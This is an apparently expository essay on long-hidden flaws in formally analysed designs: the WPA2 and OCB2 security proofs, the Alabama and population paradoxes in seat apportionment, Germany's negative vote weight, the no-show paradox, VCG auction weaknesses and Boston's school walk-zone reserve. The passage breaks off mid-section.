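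The flaw had stayed hidden for 13 years after IEEE approved the handshake in 2004, and for 12 years after the first proofs. Fixing it took more than one attempt. According to Cremers and colleagues, Vanhoef and Piessens argued only informally for the countermeasures they proposed, and IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found new variants of the attack that bypassed both the proposed countermeasures and the adopted one. Cremers and colleagues later built a model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks and proved that some of the newer countermeasures work.

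### OCB2 and its building block

OCB2 is an authenticated encryption scheme, so it hides a message and lets the receiver detect any change to it. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof that nobody could break it efficiently without breaking the cipher it uses, such as AES. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) reported attacks that work whichever cipher it uses.

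A block cipher E scrambles a block of fixed length, 128 bits for AES, under a secret key. OCB2 combines each block with a mask that depends on its position, because applying E directly would give equal results for equal blocks. The sender picks a new nonce N for each message and computes L = E(N). The mask is 2L for position 1, 4L for position 2, and so on. These multiplications follow special rules for strings of bits, and the attack uses only one, 3X = 2X ⊕ X.

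OCB2 applies a mask Δ to a block X in two ways:

- XEX masks both the input and the output: E(X ⊕ Δ) ⊕ Δ.
- XE masks only the input: E(X ⊕ Δ).

Rogaway called the combination XEX* and proved it secure as long as nobody runs XE backwards or uses the same mask for both XE and XEX. The second restriction matters because an attacker with both results for the same block X could XOR them, which would cancel E(X ⊕ Δ) and leave the secret mask Δ.

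OCB2 uses XEX for every block except the last. For the last block, it applies XE to a public value that encodes the block's length, and XORs the result with the block. To make the tag, it XORs all the message blocks together and applies XE to the total, with a mask three times that of the last position. The receiver rejects any message whose tag is wrong.

OCB2 can use XE and XEX with the same mask in two messages that have the same nonce but different lengths, though never within one message. In a two-block message, position 1 is an ordinary block, so OCB2 uses XEX there. In a one-block message, position 1 is the last block, so OCB2 uses XE. The mask is 2L in both cases. An honest sender never reuses a nonce, but an attacker can put an old one on a forged message.

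### The faulty step in the proof

Minematsu (2018), in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*, divided Rogaway's proof into three claims: OCB2 is a larger construction that runs on XEX*, XEX* is secure against anyone who obeys its restrictions, and the larger construction is secure when it runs on an ideal replacement for XEX*. All three are true, but to prove OCB2 secure, the proof must also show that OCB2 always obeys those restrictions, even when a receiver decrypts something an attacker has written.

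Rogaway's paper dealt with this only briefly, appealing to an intuition about which cipher calls need stronger protection. Its definition of forgery may have helped hide the problem. The attacker submits a forged message at the end, and the game never runs the decryption that decides whether the forgery succeeds, which is when the forbidden use of XE happens.

WPA2 and OCB2 had a similar gap. Each had a component that was secure only under a certain condition, and nobody had shown that the rest of the system met it. For OCB2, however, Rogaway had published a theorem about the whole scheme, so readers had good reason to think he had checked that the condition was met.

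### A forgery with one short message

Let F be the public value that encodes a full block. The attacker needs the sender to encrypt one two-block message whose first block is F and whose second block, M₂, is anything the attacker knows. The two encrypted blocks are

C₁ = E(F ⊕ 2L) ⊕ 2L

C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(F ⊕ 4L).

The attacker then sends the receiver a one-block message with the same nonce. Its encrypted block is C₁ ⊕ F, and its tag is C₂ ⊕ M₂. The receiver processes it as follows:

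1. This is now the last block, so the receiver computes E(F ⊕ 2L) without masking the output. By the first equation, this equals C₁ ⊕ 2L.
2. The receiver XORs this with the encrypted block C₁ ⊕ F. C₁ cancels, and the decrypted message is F ⊕ 2L.
3. To check the tag, the receiver computes E(F ⊕ 2L ⊕ 3·2L). Since 3·2L = 4L ⊕ 2L, the two copies of 2L cancel and leave E(F ⊕ 4L).
4. By the second equation, that equals C₂ ⊕ M₂, the tag the attacker sent. The receiver accepts the message.

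The forgery always succeeds and requires only a few XORs. Inoue and Minematsu confirmed that their attacks work against the OCB2 reference code. On its own, this forgery might do little harm, because the attacker doesn't choose the forged message, which looks random. But an attacker who learns what the receiver decrypted can work out L. Since L = E(N), this reveals an input-output pair for the cipher. Minematsu showed how to collect more such pairs and use them to forge messages of the attacker's choice.

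### Three weeks of further attacks

Inoue and Minematsu posted their report to a public archive on 30 October 2018, stating in the abstract that their attacks did not break OCB2's privacy. About two weeks later, Bertram Poettering announced an attack on confidentiality. Three days after that, Iwata (2018) showed in *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2* how an attacker who can get messages of their choice encrypted and decrypted could recover the original message. The researchers combined their results in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019). By then, ISO was removing OCB2 from its standards.

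The authenticity flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years after publication and nine years after ISO adopted the design. Attacks on confidentiality followed in less than three weeks. The design had not changed, but experts now had a reason to doubt it and knew where to look. A hazard rate estimated from the first 14 years would have been no help in predicting how quickly these attacks came.

A small repair, using XEX for the last block too, makes Rogaway's argument work for OCB2. The attacks do not affect the earlier OCB1 or the later OCB3, which keep the masks for XE and XEX separate. But *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces allowing for a break* (2024) traced a loss of both confidentiality and authenticity in OCB3 to an implicit condition in its proof, 13 years after the scheme was published.

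### Who had reason to recheck the proofs

Researchers found the flaws when they happened to be rereading something, although anyone adopting these designs had reason to recheck the proofs. According to the discoverers' FAQ, reposted in CocoonTech's *Breaking WPA2 by forcing nonce reuse*, the Wi-Fi attack began when Vanhoef was double-checking claims for another paper. He wondered whether a key would be reinstalled if the software called a certain function again, according to a slide in Vanhoef (2017), *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse*. That question came from reading code, and the existing proofs would not have prompted it because they did not model key installation.

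Inoue and Minematsu were rereading OCB2's security proof for educational purposes and looking for possible improvements when they noticed a small gap. They believed the scheme was secure, so they tried several times to repair the proof before they found the forgery. Minematsu was unusually well placed to notice the flaw because he had designed a related encryption mode and, in 2009, co-written a paper generalizing XEX*. That work did not lead him to the flaw, perhaps because XEX* is sound and the error was in how OCB2 used it.

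Academic reviewers have weaker incentives to check proofs. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, blame a culture of conference deadlines, in which authors put proofs in appendices that reviewers are not expected to read. Researchers get credit for their own papers, not for working through someone else's long proof. Koblitz and Menezes also note that cryptographers posted fewer than four papers a week to the field's main online archive in 2002 and 24 a week in 2018.

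They list ten notable security proofs in which others later found errors. Going by publication years, the errors took 2 to 11 years to come to light, with a median of 7.5. These figures cover only errors already found, not all of which led to attacks.

### Whether proofs discourage scrutiny

Koblitz and Menezes argue that a proof can discourage people from studying a design: "why bother, since it has already been proven secure?" They present this as a possibility and give no data on how much attention designs receive with and without proofs.

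The evidence from these two cases is anecdotal. Vanhoef recalled being asked at his doctoral defense in July 2016 whether WPA2 was really secure. He answered that it seemed so, because it had a proof and nobody had attacked it successfully in 14 years. Inoue and Minematsu wrote that people widely believed in OCB2 because of its proofs. Both accounts suggest that proofs made experts more confident, but neither shows that anyone did less checking as a result.

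Other features of WPA2 could also have kept researchers away. The standard runs to more than 3,000 pages. Green complained in Cryptography Engineering that it was hard for outsiders to obtain and did not formally describe the handshake's states. Cremers and colleagues suspected that researchers avoided WPA2 because its mechanisms share counters in ways that are hard to analyze. They contrasted it with TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures web traffic, which many groups analyzed in detail. The work on TLS 1.3 shows that one proof does not always end further research on a protocol.

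OCB2 also received attention. Minematsu listed six outside studies of the OCB family from 2002 to 2017. They examined whether the proven limits were tight, what happens when users repeat nonces, and whether weaker assumptions would suffice. None reported the flaw. The proof may have influenced what these researchers studied more than how much they studied it, since several of their questions start from the theorem. This is only a guess based on the topics of six papers. Testing it would require similar designs with and without proofs, and some record of how much time experts had spent on each.

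### The case for proofs

Galois, which sells formal verification and so has an interest in the matter, defended the WPA2 proofs within days of the attack. Its post *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* argued that a good proof should discourage further work, but only on the exact question it settles, so that people looking for flaws can concentrate on everything else. On this view, complacency comes from researchers who write "we have proved this protocol secure" when their theorem covers much less. The post also pointed out that Changhua He and John Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2005 proof, had found a problem in an early version of WPA2, and that their finding led to a change in the standard.

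Koblitz and Menezes accept part of this defense. They agree that proofs rule out whole categories of attack and that an obstacle in a proof can expose a weakness in the design. The defense works well for WPA2. The handshake theorems gave researchers good reason not to spend time trying to extract the session key, and Vanhoef's attack did not extract it. The defense works less well for OCB2, where the theorem ruling out forgery was false. Even so, OCB2's proof was precise enough for two readers to find the faulty step, which led them to the attack.

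A proof can also be valid for a slightly different protocol from the one people use. Koblitz and Menezes give the example of Bluetooth pairing, in which two devices agree on a key by exchanging points on a curve, and their owner checks that both show the same six-digit number. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell proved the security of a version in which the six digits depended on both the x- and y-coordinates of the points, but in the real protocol they depended only on x. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker could replace both y-coordinates with zero without changing the digits. In a quarter of cases, both devices then computed a key of zero, which the attacker knew.

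## Seat allocation and voting rules with paradoxes found in use

Rules for allotting seats can fail even when no one tries to exploit them. Officials in the United States and Germany followed such rules for decades before anyone reported that a state could lose a seat because the legislature grew, or that a party could lose one because it won more votes. In both countries the failure was easy to check once someone compared the seats allotted under different legislature sizes or vote totals.

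### Hamilton's method and the Alabama paradox

The US Constitution requires Congress to divide the seats in the House of Representatives among the states by population. A state's exact share, called its quota, is its fraction of the national population multiplied by the number of seats. Quotas are almost never whole numbers. In 1792 Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, proposed rounding every quota down and then giving the leftover seats, one each, to the states with the largest fractions. Procaccia (2025), in *Apportionment in the 19th Century*, applies the method to three states with populations of 6, 6 and 2:

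| State | Population | Quota of 10 seats | Seats | Quota of 11 seats | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4.286 | 4 | 4.714 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 4.286 | 4 | 4.714 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 1.429 | 2 | 1.571 | 1 |

With 10 seats, rounding down assigns nine, and C gets the last one because its fraction, 0.429, is the largest. With 11 seats, rounding down still assigns nine, but A and B now have the largest fractions and get the remaining two. C loses a seat because the House grew, though no population changed.

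The paradox occurs because an extra seat raises each state's quota by that state's share of the population. This share is 0.429 for A and B but only 0.143 for C, so the fractional parts of the large states' quotas can overtake that of a small state. Janson and Linusson (2011), in *The Probability of the Alabama Paradox*, calculated that with many states of random sizes, a state loses a seat in this way about once for every eight seats added. The two largest states never lose one this way, and small states are affected most, although the method does not favor large states on average.

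Congress passed a bill using Hamilton's method in 1792, but President Washington vetoed it. The method became law only in 1850, when Samuel Vinton proposed it again. After the 1870 census, someone noticed that Rhode Island would get two seats in a House of 270 but only one in a House of 280. According to Janson and Linusson, few others noticed.

After the 1880 census, C. W. Seaton, chief clerk of the Census Office, computed the seat allocation for every House size from 275 to 350. Alabama had eight seats in a House of 299 but seven in a House of 300. Seaton reported this in a letter to Congress. A state's loss of a seat when the House grows became known as the Alabama paradox. At the average rate that Janson and Linusson found, a table covering 75 successive increases would contain about nine such cases. Real state populations are not random, so this estimate is rough, but anyone who drew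 up such a table was likely to find the problem.

| Clock starts at | Ends at Rhode Island case (1871) | Ends at Seaton's finding (1881) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal (1792) | 79 years | 89 years |
| Adoption (1850) | 21 years | 31 years |

The longer figures make the flaw seem better hidden than it was. Congress did not use the method for the first 58 years, and then needed it only once a decade. Seeing the paradox requires comparing allocations for two House sizes from the same census, so the main opportunities came when Congress was choosing a new House size. Someone noticed the paradox at the third census after adoption, counting 1850 as the first, and it became widely known at the fourth.

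### Twenty more years of use

Congress kept Hamilton's method after Seaton's letter. It avoided arguments by choosing House sizes (325 seats in the 1880s and 356 in the 1890s) at which the method agreed with Senator Daniel Webster's rival method. Caulfield's *Apportioning Representatives in the United States Congress* describes the tables that officials made after the 1900 census for every House size from 350 to 400. In these tables, Maine's delegation switched between three and four seats five times between House sizes of 382 and 391. Colorado got three seats at every size except 357, where it got two. The chair of the House committee in charge, whom Caulfield calls "no friend of the Colorado Populists", proposed a House of 357.

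The proposal caused an uproar. Congress rejected it and adopted Webster's method with 386 seats. The flaw was already known, but Congress replaced the rule only after the flaw became a tool for someone who could choose the House size.

Webster's method divides each state's population by a common divisor and rounds to the nearest whole number. Officials adjust the divisor until the seats add up to the right total. They lower the divisor to add a seat, which raises every state's quotient, so no state can lose a seat. All divisor methods work this way and differ only in how they round.

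### The population and new-states paradoxes

Hamilton's method has two other paradoxes, which Procaccia illustrates with the same three starting populations. The House has 10 seats in the first two cases below and 13 in the third, after state D joins and adds three seats.

| State | At first | After populations change | After D joins instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 145 people, quota 1.45, 2 seats | 147 people, quota 1.55, 1 seat | 145 people, quota 1.50, 1 seat |
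| B | 340 people, quota 3.40, 3 seats | 338 people, quota 3.56, 4 seats | 340 people, quota 3.51, 4 seats |
| C | 515 people, quota 5.15, 5 seats | 465 people, quota 4.89, 5 seats | 515 people, quota 5.31, 5 seats |
| D | | | 260 people, quota 2.68, 3 seats |

In the population paradox, state A loses a seat to state B even though A's population grows and B's shrinks. A fall in the population of a third state, C, raises both their quotas, and B's rises more because B is bigger. In the new-states paradox, A loses a seat to B because state D joins, even though the total number of seats increases by D's fair share.

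The usual real example of the population paradox comes from 1900 and 1901, when Virginia's population grew by 1.06% and Maine's by 0.7%, yet Hamilton's method would have moved a seat from Virginia to Maine. It is not clear when anyone first noticed the paradox. *Apportionment* (JWR, 2006), a set of mathematics notes, dates the discovery to around 1900 but takes this from a course website. Congress's 1901 allocation used the 1900 census, not the 1901 populations, so the example may be a later reconstruction. If the date is right, the paradox was discovered about 108 years after the method was proposed and 50 years after it was adopted.

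The new-states paradox came to light in 1907, when Oklahoma joined the Union with five seats and the House grew from 386 to 391. Recalculating by Hamilton's method would have moved a seat from New York to Maine. Congress had already replaced that method, as JWR's own timeline shows, although JWR and Procaccia both write that it was still in use. Caulfield explains that clerks were examining what the old method would have done. The flaw surfaced 115 years after the method was proposed and 57 years after it was adopted, when it could no longer affect the House.

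Divisor methods avoid both problems. If a growing state loses a seat, the divisor must have risen. A shrinking state's quotient must then have fallen, so that state can't have gained a seat. If a new state joins with the number of seats that the current divisor gives it, officials can keep that divisor, and no other state's allocation changes.

Lawmakers continued to adopt Hamilton's method after the Alabama paradox was published. Germany first used it for a federal election in 1987, under the name Hare–Niemeyer, more than a century after Seaton's letter. Pehle (2008), in *Die Bundestagswahlen von 2005 und 2009*, reports that Germany decided to replace it in 2008, about nine years after an official recommendation to do so. Janson and Linusson note that Sweden still uses it to divide seats among constituencies, and Denmark to divide them among parties. Both countries fix the number of seats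 in advance, which makes the Alabama paradox less of a concern.

### How extra votes cost a German party seats

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, had a different problem that changing the rounding method could not solve. Each voter has two votes. The first is for a local candidate, and whoever gets the most first votes in a constituency wins its seat. The second is for a party's list of candidates in the voter's state. Under the law in force in 2005, officials allotted seats in three steps:

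1. They divided the regular seats among the parties in proportion to their second votes nationwide.
2. They divided each party's seats among its state lists, in proportion to its second votes in each state.
3. They subtracted the constituencies the party had won in a state from its share there, and filled the remaining seats from the list.

If a party won more constituencies in a state than its share of seats under step 2, it kept the surplus. These overhang seats enlarged the Bundestag beyond its normal size.

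An invented example shows what can go wrong. A parliament has 100 regular seats and a million people cast second votes, so each seat takes about 10,000 votes. One party has supporters in two states, East and West, and wins five constituencies in East. In a second version of the example, 2,000 of its supporters in East withhold their second votes but still vote for its local candidates.

| | East | West | Total |
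|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone casts a second vote** | | | |
| Second votes | 36,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of the party's 10 seats | 3.6, rounded to 4 | 6.4, rounded to 6 | 10 |
| Final seats | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| **2,000 supporters in East withhold theirs** | | | |
| Second votes | 34,000 | 64,000 | 98,000 |
| Share of the party's 10 seats | 3.47, rounded to 3 | 6.53, rounded to 7 | 10 |
| Final seats | 5 | 7 | 12 |

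The 2,000 lost votes are too few to change the party's national entitlement of 10 seats, but losing them moves one of those seats from East to West. East's delegation does not shrink, because the party keeps all five constituencies it won there. West's delegation grows by one, so the party gains a seat by losing votes. Germans call this *negatives Stimmgewicht*, or negative vote weight.

### From 1957 to the Dresden vote

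Lübbert (2009), in *Negative Stimmgewichte und die Reform des Bundestags-Wahlrechts*, traces the effect to rules first used in the 1957 election, which divided seats first among parties and then among their state lists. As far as Pehle could tell, the constitutional lawyer Hans Meyer was the first to discuss it in the academic literature, in 1994, 37 years after the rules were adopted. Meyer calculated that the Christian Democrats (CDU) would have won two more seats in the 1994 election with 4,000 fewer second votes in Thuringia and 41,000 fewer in Saxony.

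Two things had helped to hide the flaw. Overhang seats had long been common, but Pehle notes that more of them arose after German reunification in 1990, so the effect probably had fewer opportunities to occur before then. The official result of an ordinary election also doesn't show that some voters harmed their own party. Pappi and Herrmann (2010), in *Überhangmandate ohne negatives Stimmgewicht*, point out that when everyone votes on the same day, seeing the effect requires asking what would have happened if the votes had been different.

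Meyer's report changed little at first. He represented the applicants in a Federal Constitutional Court case about overhang seats and presented his example to the judges. In 1997 they split four to four on whether these seats were constitutional. They mentioned in the judgment that the federal returning officer thought the effect was possible, but neither group discussed it further.

A candidate in the Dresden I constituency died shortly before the federal election of 18 September 2005, and officials postponed the vote there by two weeks, so voters there already knew the results from the rest of the country. Martin Fehndrich showed on the website Wahlrecht.de that the CDU would lose a seat in North Rhine-Westphalia if it won about 42,000 second votes in Dresden. Pehle gives the threshold as 41,225. The CDU's best course was to ask its supporters for their first votes only. It received 57,931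 first votes and 38,208 second votes, which kept it below the threshold.

Meyer had published the theory 11 years earlier, but the delayed vote in Dresden turned a hypothetical calculation into advice that voters could follow, which brought the problem to wider public attention.

### The 2008 ruling

On 3 July 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the rules behind the effect violated the constitutional principles that votes must count equally and that voters must elect members directly. Its press release on the ruling, *Provisions of the Federal Electoral Act from which the effect of negative* (2008), explains that a vote must be able to help the party it was cast for. Voters also could not tell whether their votes would help their party or defeat one of its candidates.

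The judges decided that representing the states fairly did not justify the effect. They also found that lawmakers could combine local candidates with proportional representation without causing it. The effect was not rare, and it usually affected the result when overhang seats arose. In 2005, for example, the Social Democrats could have won another seat if they had received about 19,500 fewer second votes in Hamburg.

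The Court left the 2005 election result in place and gave parliament until 30 June 2011 to change the law.

### A replacement with the same flaw

The governing parties introduced a bill on 28 June 2011, two days before the deadline. They said in its explanatory text (Bundestag, 2011) that it would remove the unconstitutional effect by ending the link between a party's state lists. Officials would first divide the seats among the states by the number of people who voted in each, then divide each state's seats among the parties. The bill kept overhang seats. The governing parties stood to lose if these were abolished, because all 24 in the 2009 election had gone to the Christian Democrats, as DW reported.

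Parliament had evidence before it voted that the bill would not eliminate the effect. For a parliamentary hearing, v. Knobloch reported on 1,000 simulated elections resembling that of 2005 and 1,000 resembling that of 2009. Under the old law, the effect occurred an average of 9.7 times per election in the first set and 8.8 in the second. Under the governing parties' bill, the average was 3.8 in both. The simulations held turnout fixed, so a party's loss of second votes in a state did not change the state's number of seats. The cases that remained under the bill came from a separate provision for leftover votes.

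According to Sacksofsky's *Antragsschrift Wahlrechtsreform 2011* (2012), Parliament passed an amended version in September by 294 votes to 241, strictly along party lines. On 14 October the upper house decided not to challenge it. The same day, Wahlrecht.de published *Beispiele für negatives Stimmgewicht nach dem neuen Wahlgesetz* (2011), which gave two counterexamples in which supporters stayed at home, lowering turnout.

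One example used the Dresden vote that had led to the 2008 ruling. If 5,000 CDU voters had stayed at home, the new law would have given Saxony 33 seats instead of 34. The CDU's regular share in Saxony would have fallen from 11 seats to 10, but the party had won 14 constituencies there and would have kept them all. The seat Saxony lost would have gone to the CDU in Berlin, giving the party 178 seats nationally instead of 177.

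The other example involved no overhang seats. If 40,000 Left party supporters in Berlin had stayed at home in 2009, Berlin would have lost a seat to North Rhine-Westphalia, where the Left would have won it. The Greens would at first have lost the Berlin seat but regained it through the provision for leftover votes. The Left would have had 78 seats instead of 77, and no other party's total would have changed.

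Whether the new law had mostly solved the problem thus depended on which changes a test allowed. A party can lose a vote because a supporter switches to another party or stays at home, and only staying at home changes turnout. The simulations left out that case, where the new law performed worst, much as the 1989 analysis of Needham–Schroeder left out dishonest users.

The Court struck down the central provisions of the law on 25 July 2012. According to *Negatives Stimmgewicht*, a briefing by the Bundestag's research service, the Court reasoned that extra voters can earn their state another seat without earning their own party another seat there. The new seat may go to a rival party, or it may be taken from the voters' own party in another state. Grzeszick quotes the Court's finding that this was not confined to rare and negligible exceptions. The judges said the problem could be remedied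 by fixing each state's number of seats before the election according to its population or number of eligible voters.

The first version of the flaw had stayed hidden for 37 years, but critics published the second before the government promulgated the new law on 2 December 2011. They already knew what to look for and had detailed results from two elections to test. The law was adopted anyway, and the flaw was not repaired until 2013. According to Behnke, the 2013 law introduced adjustment seats, which compensate the other parties for overhang seats. It also created a risk of a greatly enlarged Bundestag.

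### The no-show paradox

Staying at home can also help voters when they are electing only one person. Under instant-runoff voting, voters rank the candidates. Officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest first places, pass those ballots to the next choice on each, and repeat this until someone has a majority. Suppose 18 people vote as follows:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
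| 6 | A, B, C |
| 5 | B, C, A |
| 7 | C, B, A |

B has the fewest first places and is eliminated. B's five ballots pass to C, who beats A by 12 to 6. The six voters in the top row have helped to elect C, the candidate they like least. If two of them had stayed at home, A would have had only four first places and would have been eliminated instead. A's four ballots would have passed to B, who would have beaten C by 9 to 7, a result all six prefer.

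Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams described and named the no-show paradox in *Paradoxes of Preferential Voting* (1983). Australia had adopted instant-runoff voting for its lower house in 1918, 65 years before the paper. The delay is shorter if an earlier critic reported the same problem.

In this example B beats both rivals in two-way contests, A by 12 to 6 and C by 11 to 7. A rule that follows Condorcet's principle always elects a candidate who beats every rival this way, so it would elect B, and the two voters would have no reason to stay at home. But Hervé Moulin proved in *Condorcet's Principle Implies the No Show Paradox* (1988) that with at least four candidates and 25 voters, under every such rule, voters can sometimes get a better result by staying at home. Computer searches later found that fewer voters are enough.

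Borda's rule avoids the paradox. In its usual form, each ballot gives candidates points according to their rank. Your ballot always gives more points to a candidate you prefer than to one you like less, so casting it can't change the winner from the first to the second. Plurality rule also avoids the paradox, but neither rule would have elected the candidate who beat every rival in the 21-voter election described earlier.

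### The Balinski–Young theorem

Seat allocation has a similar conflict. An allocation satisfies the quota rule if every state gets its quota rounded either up or down. Hamilton's method satisfies this rule by construction. In *Fair Representation* (1982), Michel Balinski and Peyton Young proved that no method can always satisfy the quota rule and avoid the population paradox.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that, under mild conditions such as treating all states alike, only divisor methods avoid the population paradox. The second shows that every divisor method breaks the quota rule for some set of populations. A case with four states and 100 seats shows how Webster's method does so:

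| State | Population | Quota | Divisor 100 | Divisor 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,541 | 95.41 | 95 | 94 |
| B | 152 | 1.52 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 153 | 1.53 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 154 | 1.54 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 101 | 100 |

A divisor of 100 gives one seat too many. Raising it to 101 lowers A's result by almost a whole seat, to 94.47, but barely changes the others, which still round up. A therefore gets 94 seats, although its quota rounded down is 95. Such cases have also occurred in practice. After the 1820 census, Congress used Thomas Jefferson's divisor method, which always rounds down, and New York received 34 seats with a quota of only 32.5.

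### Avoidable errors and unavoidable prices

The theorem shows that if a method always gives every state its quota, rounded up or down, a growing state will sometimes lose a seat to a shrinking one. Avoiding this population paradox means accepting quota violations like A's. Congress did not know in 1850 that it was making this choice, and the theorem appeared 190 years after Hamilton's proposal. The paradox was still a hidden flaw for Congress, though no replacement could have avoided it without giving up the quota rule.

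As JWR explains, Balinski and Young published a method in 1975 that satisfies the quota rule and avoids the Alabama paradox, so no state loses a seat because the House grows. The paradox is therefore a defect of Hamilton's particular rule for handing out leftover seats. Caulfield notes that some people still consider Hamilton's method superior to the others, which is reasonable for anyone who values its simplicity and expects the number of seats to stay fixed.

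The Constitutional Court found that negative vote weight was also avoidable, but the remedies had drawbacks. One was to subtract constituency seats from a party's national total before dividing the rest among its state lists. Pappi and Herrmann calculated that in 2009 this would have cut the CDU's delegation from North Rhine-Westphalia from 45 to 37. Bremen would have had no CDU member, though its voters gave the party 80,565 second votes. Fixing each state's seats in advance avoids that, but makes votes count for more in states with low turnout. Lawmakers can debate these drawbacks openly, whereas voters have no way of knowing when their ballots count against the party they marked.

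With four or more candidates, every rule that follows Condorcet's principle is subject to the no-show paradox. Instant-runoff voting can't be defended on that ground, because it doesn't follow the principle. In the example above, it rejects B, who would beat each rival head-to-head. Its supporters can instead point out that ranking a second choice never harms your first.

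## Auction and school-assignment rules that failed their stated aims

Seat-allocation paradoxes can arise even when everyone is honest. Economists who design auctions and school-assignment rules must also allow for people who misstate what they want. They have found rules under which no one gains by lying, but such a rule can still fail the people who adopt it. Simple arithmetic is enough to show what went wrong with a famous auction design, Boston's school plan and Medicare's purchases of medical equipment. Even so, the first public reports of these flaws came from about three and a half years to several decades after each rule appeared.

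### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction

William Vickrey published the second-price auction in 1961, along with a version for selling several identical items. Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973) designed a similar way of paying for public goods. Economists combined these ideas into the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which can sell many different items at once. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, describe how it works:

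1. Each bidder reports a value for every package of items it might want.
2. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value.
3. Each winner pays for the value that its presence costs the other bidders.

To calculate bidder n's price, let V be the highest total value the other bidders could reach if n were absent, and let W be the total value they get in the chosen allocation. Bidder n pays V − W. If the items n wins are worth v to n, its profit is v − (V − W), or (v + W) − V.

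Bidder n's report cannot change V, so n wants v + W to be as large as possible. That sum is the total value of the allocation, which the auctioneer maximizes if n reports honestly. Honesty is therefore n's best strategy whatever the others report. If everyone is honest, the items go to the bidders who value them most. Under weak assumptions, no other auction of this type has both properties unless losing bidders also pay or receive money.

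### Winners who pay nothing

Suppose a government auctions two radio licenses. Bidder 1 wants only the pair and values it at $2 billion. Bidders 2 and 3 each want one license and value it at $2 billion. The auctioneer gives bidders 2 and 3 one license each, for a total value of $4 billion.

If bidder 2 were absent, the others could get a total value of 2, so V = 2. With bidder 2 present, bidder 3 still gets a license worth 2, so W = 2. Bidder 2 therefore pays 2 − 2 = 0, and so does bidder 3. The government gets nothing, although each of the three bidders was willing to pay $2 billion. If bidder 3 dropped out, revenue would rise to $2 billion.

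A bidder can exploit this by using two names. Suppose a weak bidder values one license at 0.5 and the pair at 1. Its only rival is a strong bidder who values the pair at 2 and has no use for a single license.

| | Weak bidder bids honestly | Weak bidder uses two names |
|---|---|---|
| Weak bidder's bids | 0.5 for one, 1 for both | 2 for one license under each name |
| Strong bidder's bid | 2 for both | 2 for both |
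| Who gets the licenses | Strong bidder | Weak bidder |
| Government revenue | 1 | 0 |
| True value of the licenses to the winner | 2 | 1 |

The proof that honesty is best assumes that the other bidders' reports stay fixed, but here one of those bidders is the same person under another name. Each false bid of 2 raises W for the other name, which cuts that name's price from 2 to 0. Two separate losing bidders could do the same by agreeing to bid 2 each.

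The theorem also assumes that bidders have no budget limits. With a limit, a bidder's best bid can depend on what others bid. In Ausubel and Milgrom's example, bidder A values each license at 1 but can bid no more than 1.2 in total. B bids 0.8 for one license, and C bids either 1.1 or nothing. If C bids nothing, A should bid less than 0.4 for a single license, so that the auctioneer gives it both. If C bids 1.1, A should bid more than 0.8 for a single license, or it will win nothing.

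### When the weaknesses disappear

Items are substitutes for a bidder if a higher price for one item never makes the bidder want less of another. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that if items are substitutes for every bidder, low revenue, collusion by losers and false names are no longer problems. Suppose the strong bidder would pay 1 for each license separately. The two winners in the first example would then pay 1 each. The weak bidder could still win both licenses by bidding under two names, but it would pay 2 for a pair it values at 1.

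If even one bidder violates the condition, all the weaknesses can return, depending on how the other bidders value the items. The condition is hard to rely on because the bidders who benefit most from package bidding are those who need several items together.

### Dating the discovery

Ausubel and Milgrom credit Yuko Sakurai, Makoto Yokoo and Shigeo Matsubara with the first study of false-name bidding, in 1999. The zero-revenue example comes from a 2002 paper by Ausubel and Milgrom. The two works appeared 38 and 41 years after Vickrey's paper.

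Counting from 1961 is unfair to Vickrey, however, because he assumed that each additional unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before, which makes identical items substitutes. The strong bidder violates this assumption, because its first license is worth nothing and its second is worth 2. The weaknesses arose when economists extended the design to bidders like this one. Counting from Groves's 1973 paper gives latencies of 26 and 29 years. Someone may have noticed the low revenue earlier without publishing an example.

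Dozens of studies had extended or tested the design, but Ausubel and Milgrom note that analyses often left out revenue, the main concern of private sellers. Bidding under false names may also have seemed unrealistic before people could bid online. Yokoo and colleagues subtitled a 2004 paper on the subject "new fraud in internet auctions". As with the Needham–Schroeder protocol, the attack was simple once someone dropped an assumption about who was taking part.

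### Boston's neighborhood reserve

In 1999 Boston stopped using race and ethnicity to assign children to public schools. Some residents wanted children to attend schools near home, while others wanted families to have a choice. *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2013) describes the school committee's compromise. Previously, children from the area around a school, called its walk zone, had priority for all its seats. Now they would have priority for half, and the other half would be open to everyone on equal terms. Lottery numbers would decide between children with the same priority.

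The policy defined this split without specifying which half to fill first. Suppose a school has four seats and eight applicants with lottery numbers 1 to 8, 1 being the best. Suppose also that the applicants with odd numbers live in the walk zone.

| Rule | Who gets the seats | Walk-zone children admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| Two reserved seats, filled first | 1 and 3, then 2 and 4 | 2 |
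| Two reserved seats, filled last | 1 and 2, then 3 and 5 | 3 |
| All four seats reserved | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 |

If the school fills the reserved seats first, it admits the same four children as it would with no reserve. The reserved seats go to children 1 and 3, who would have got in anyway. The remaining walk-zone children have poor lottery numbers, so they lose the open seats to children from elsewhere. If the school fills the open seats first, child 1 takes one of them, which leaves a reserved seat for child 5.

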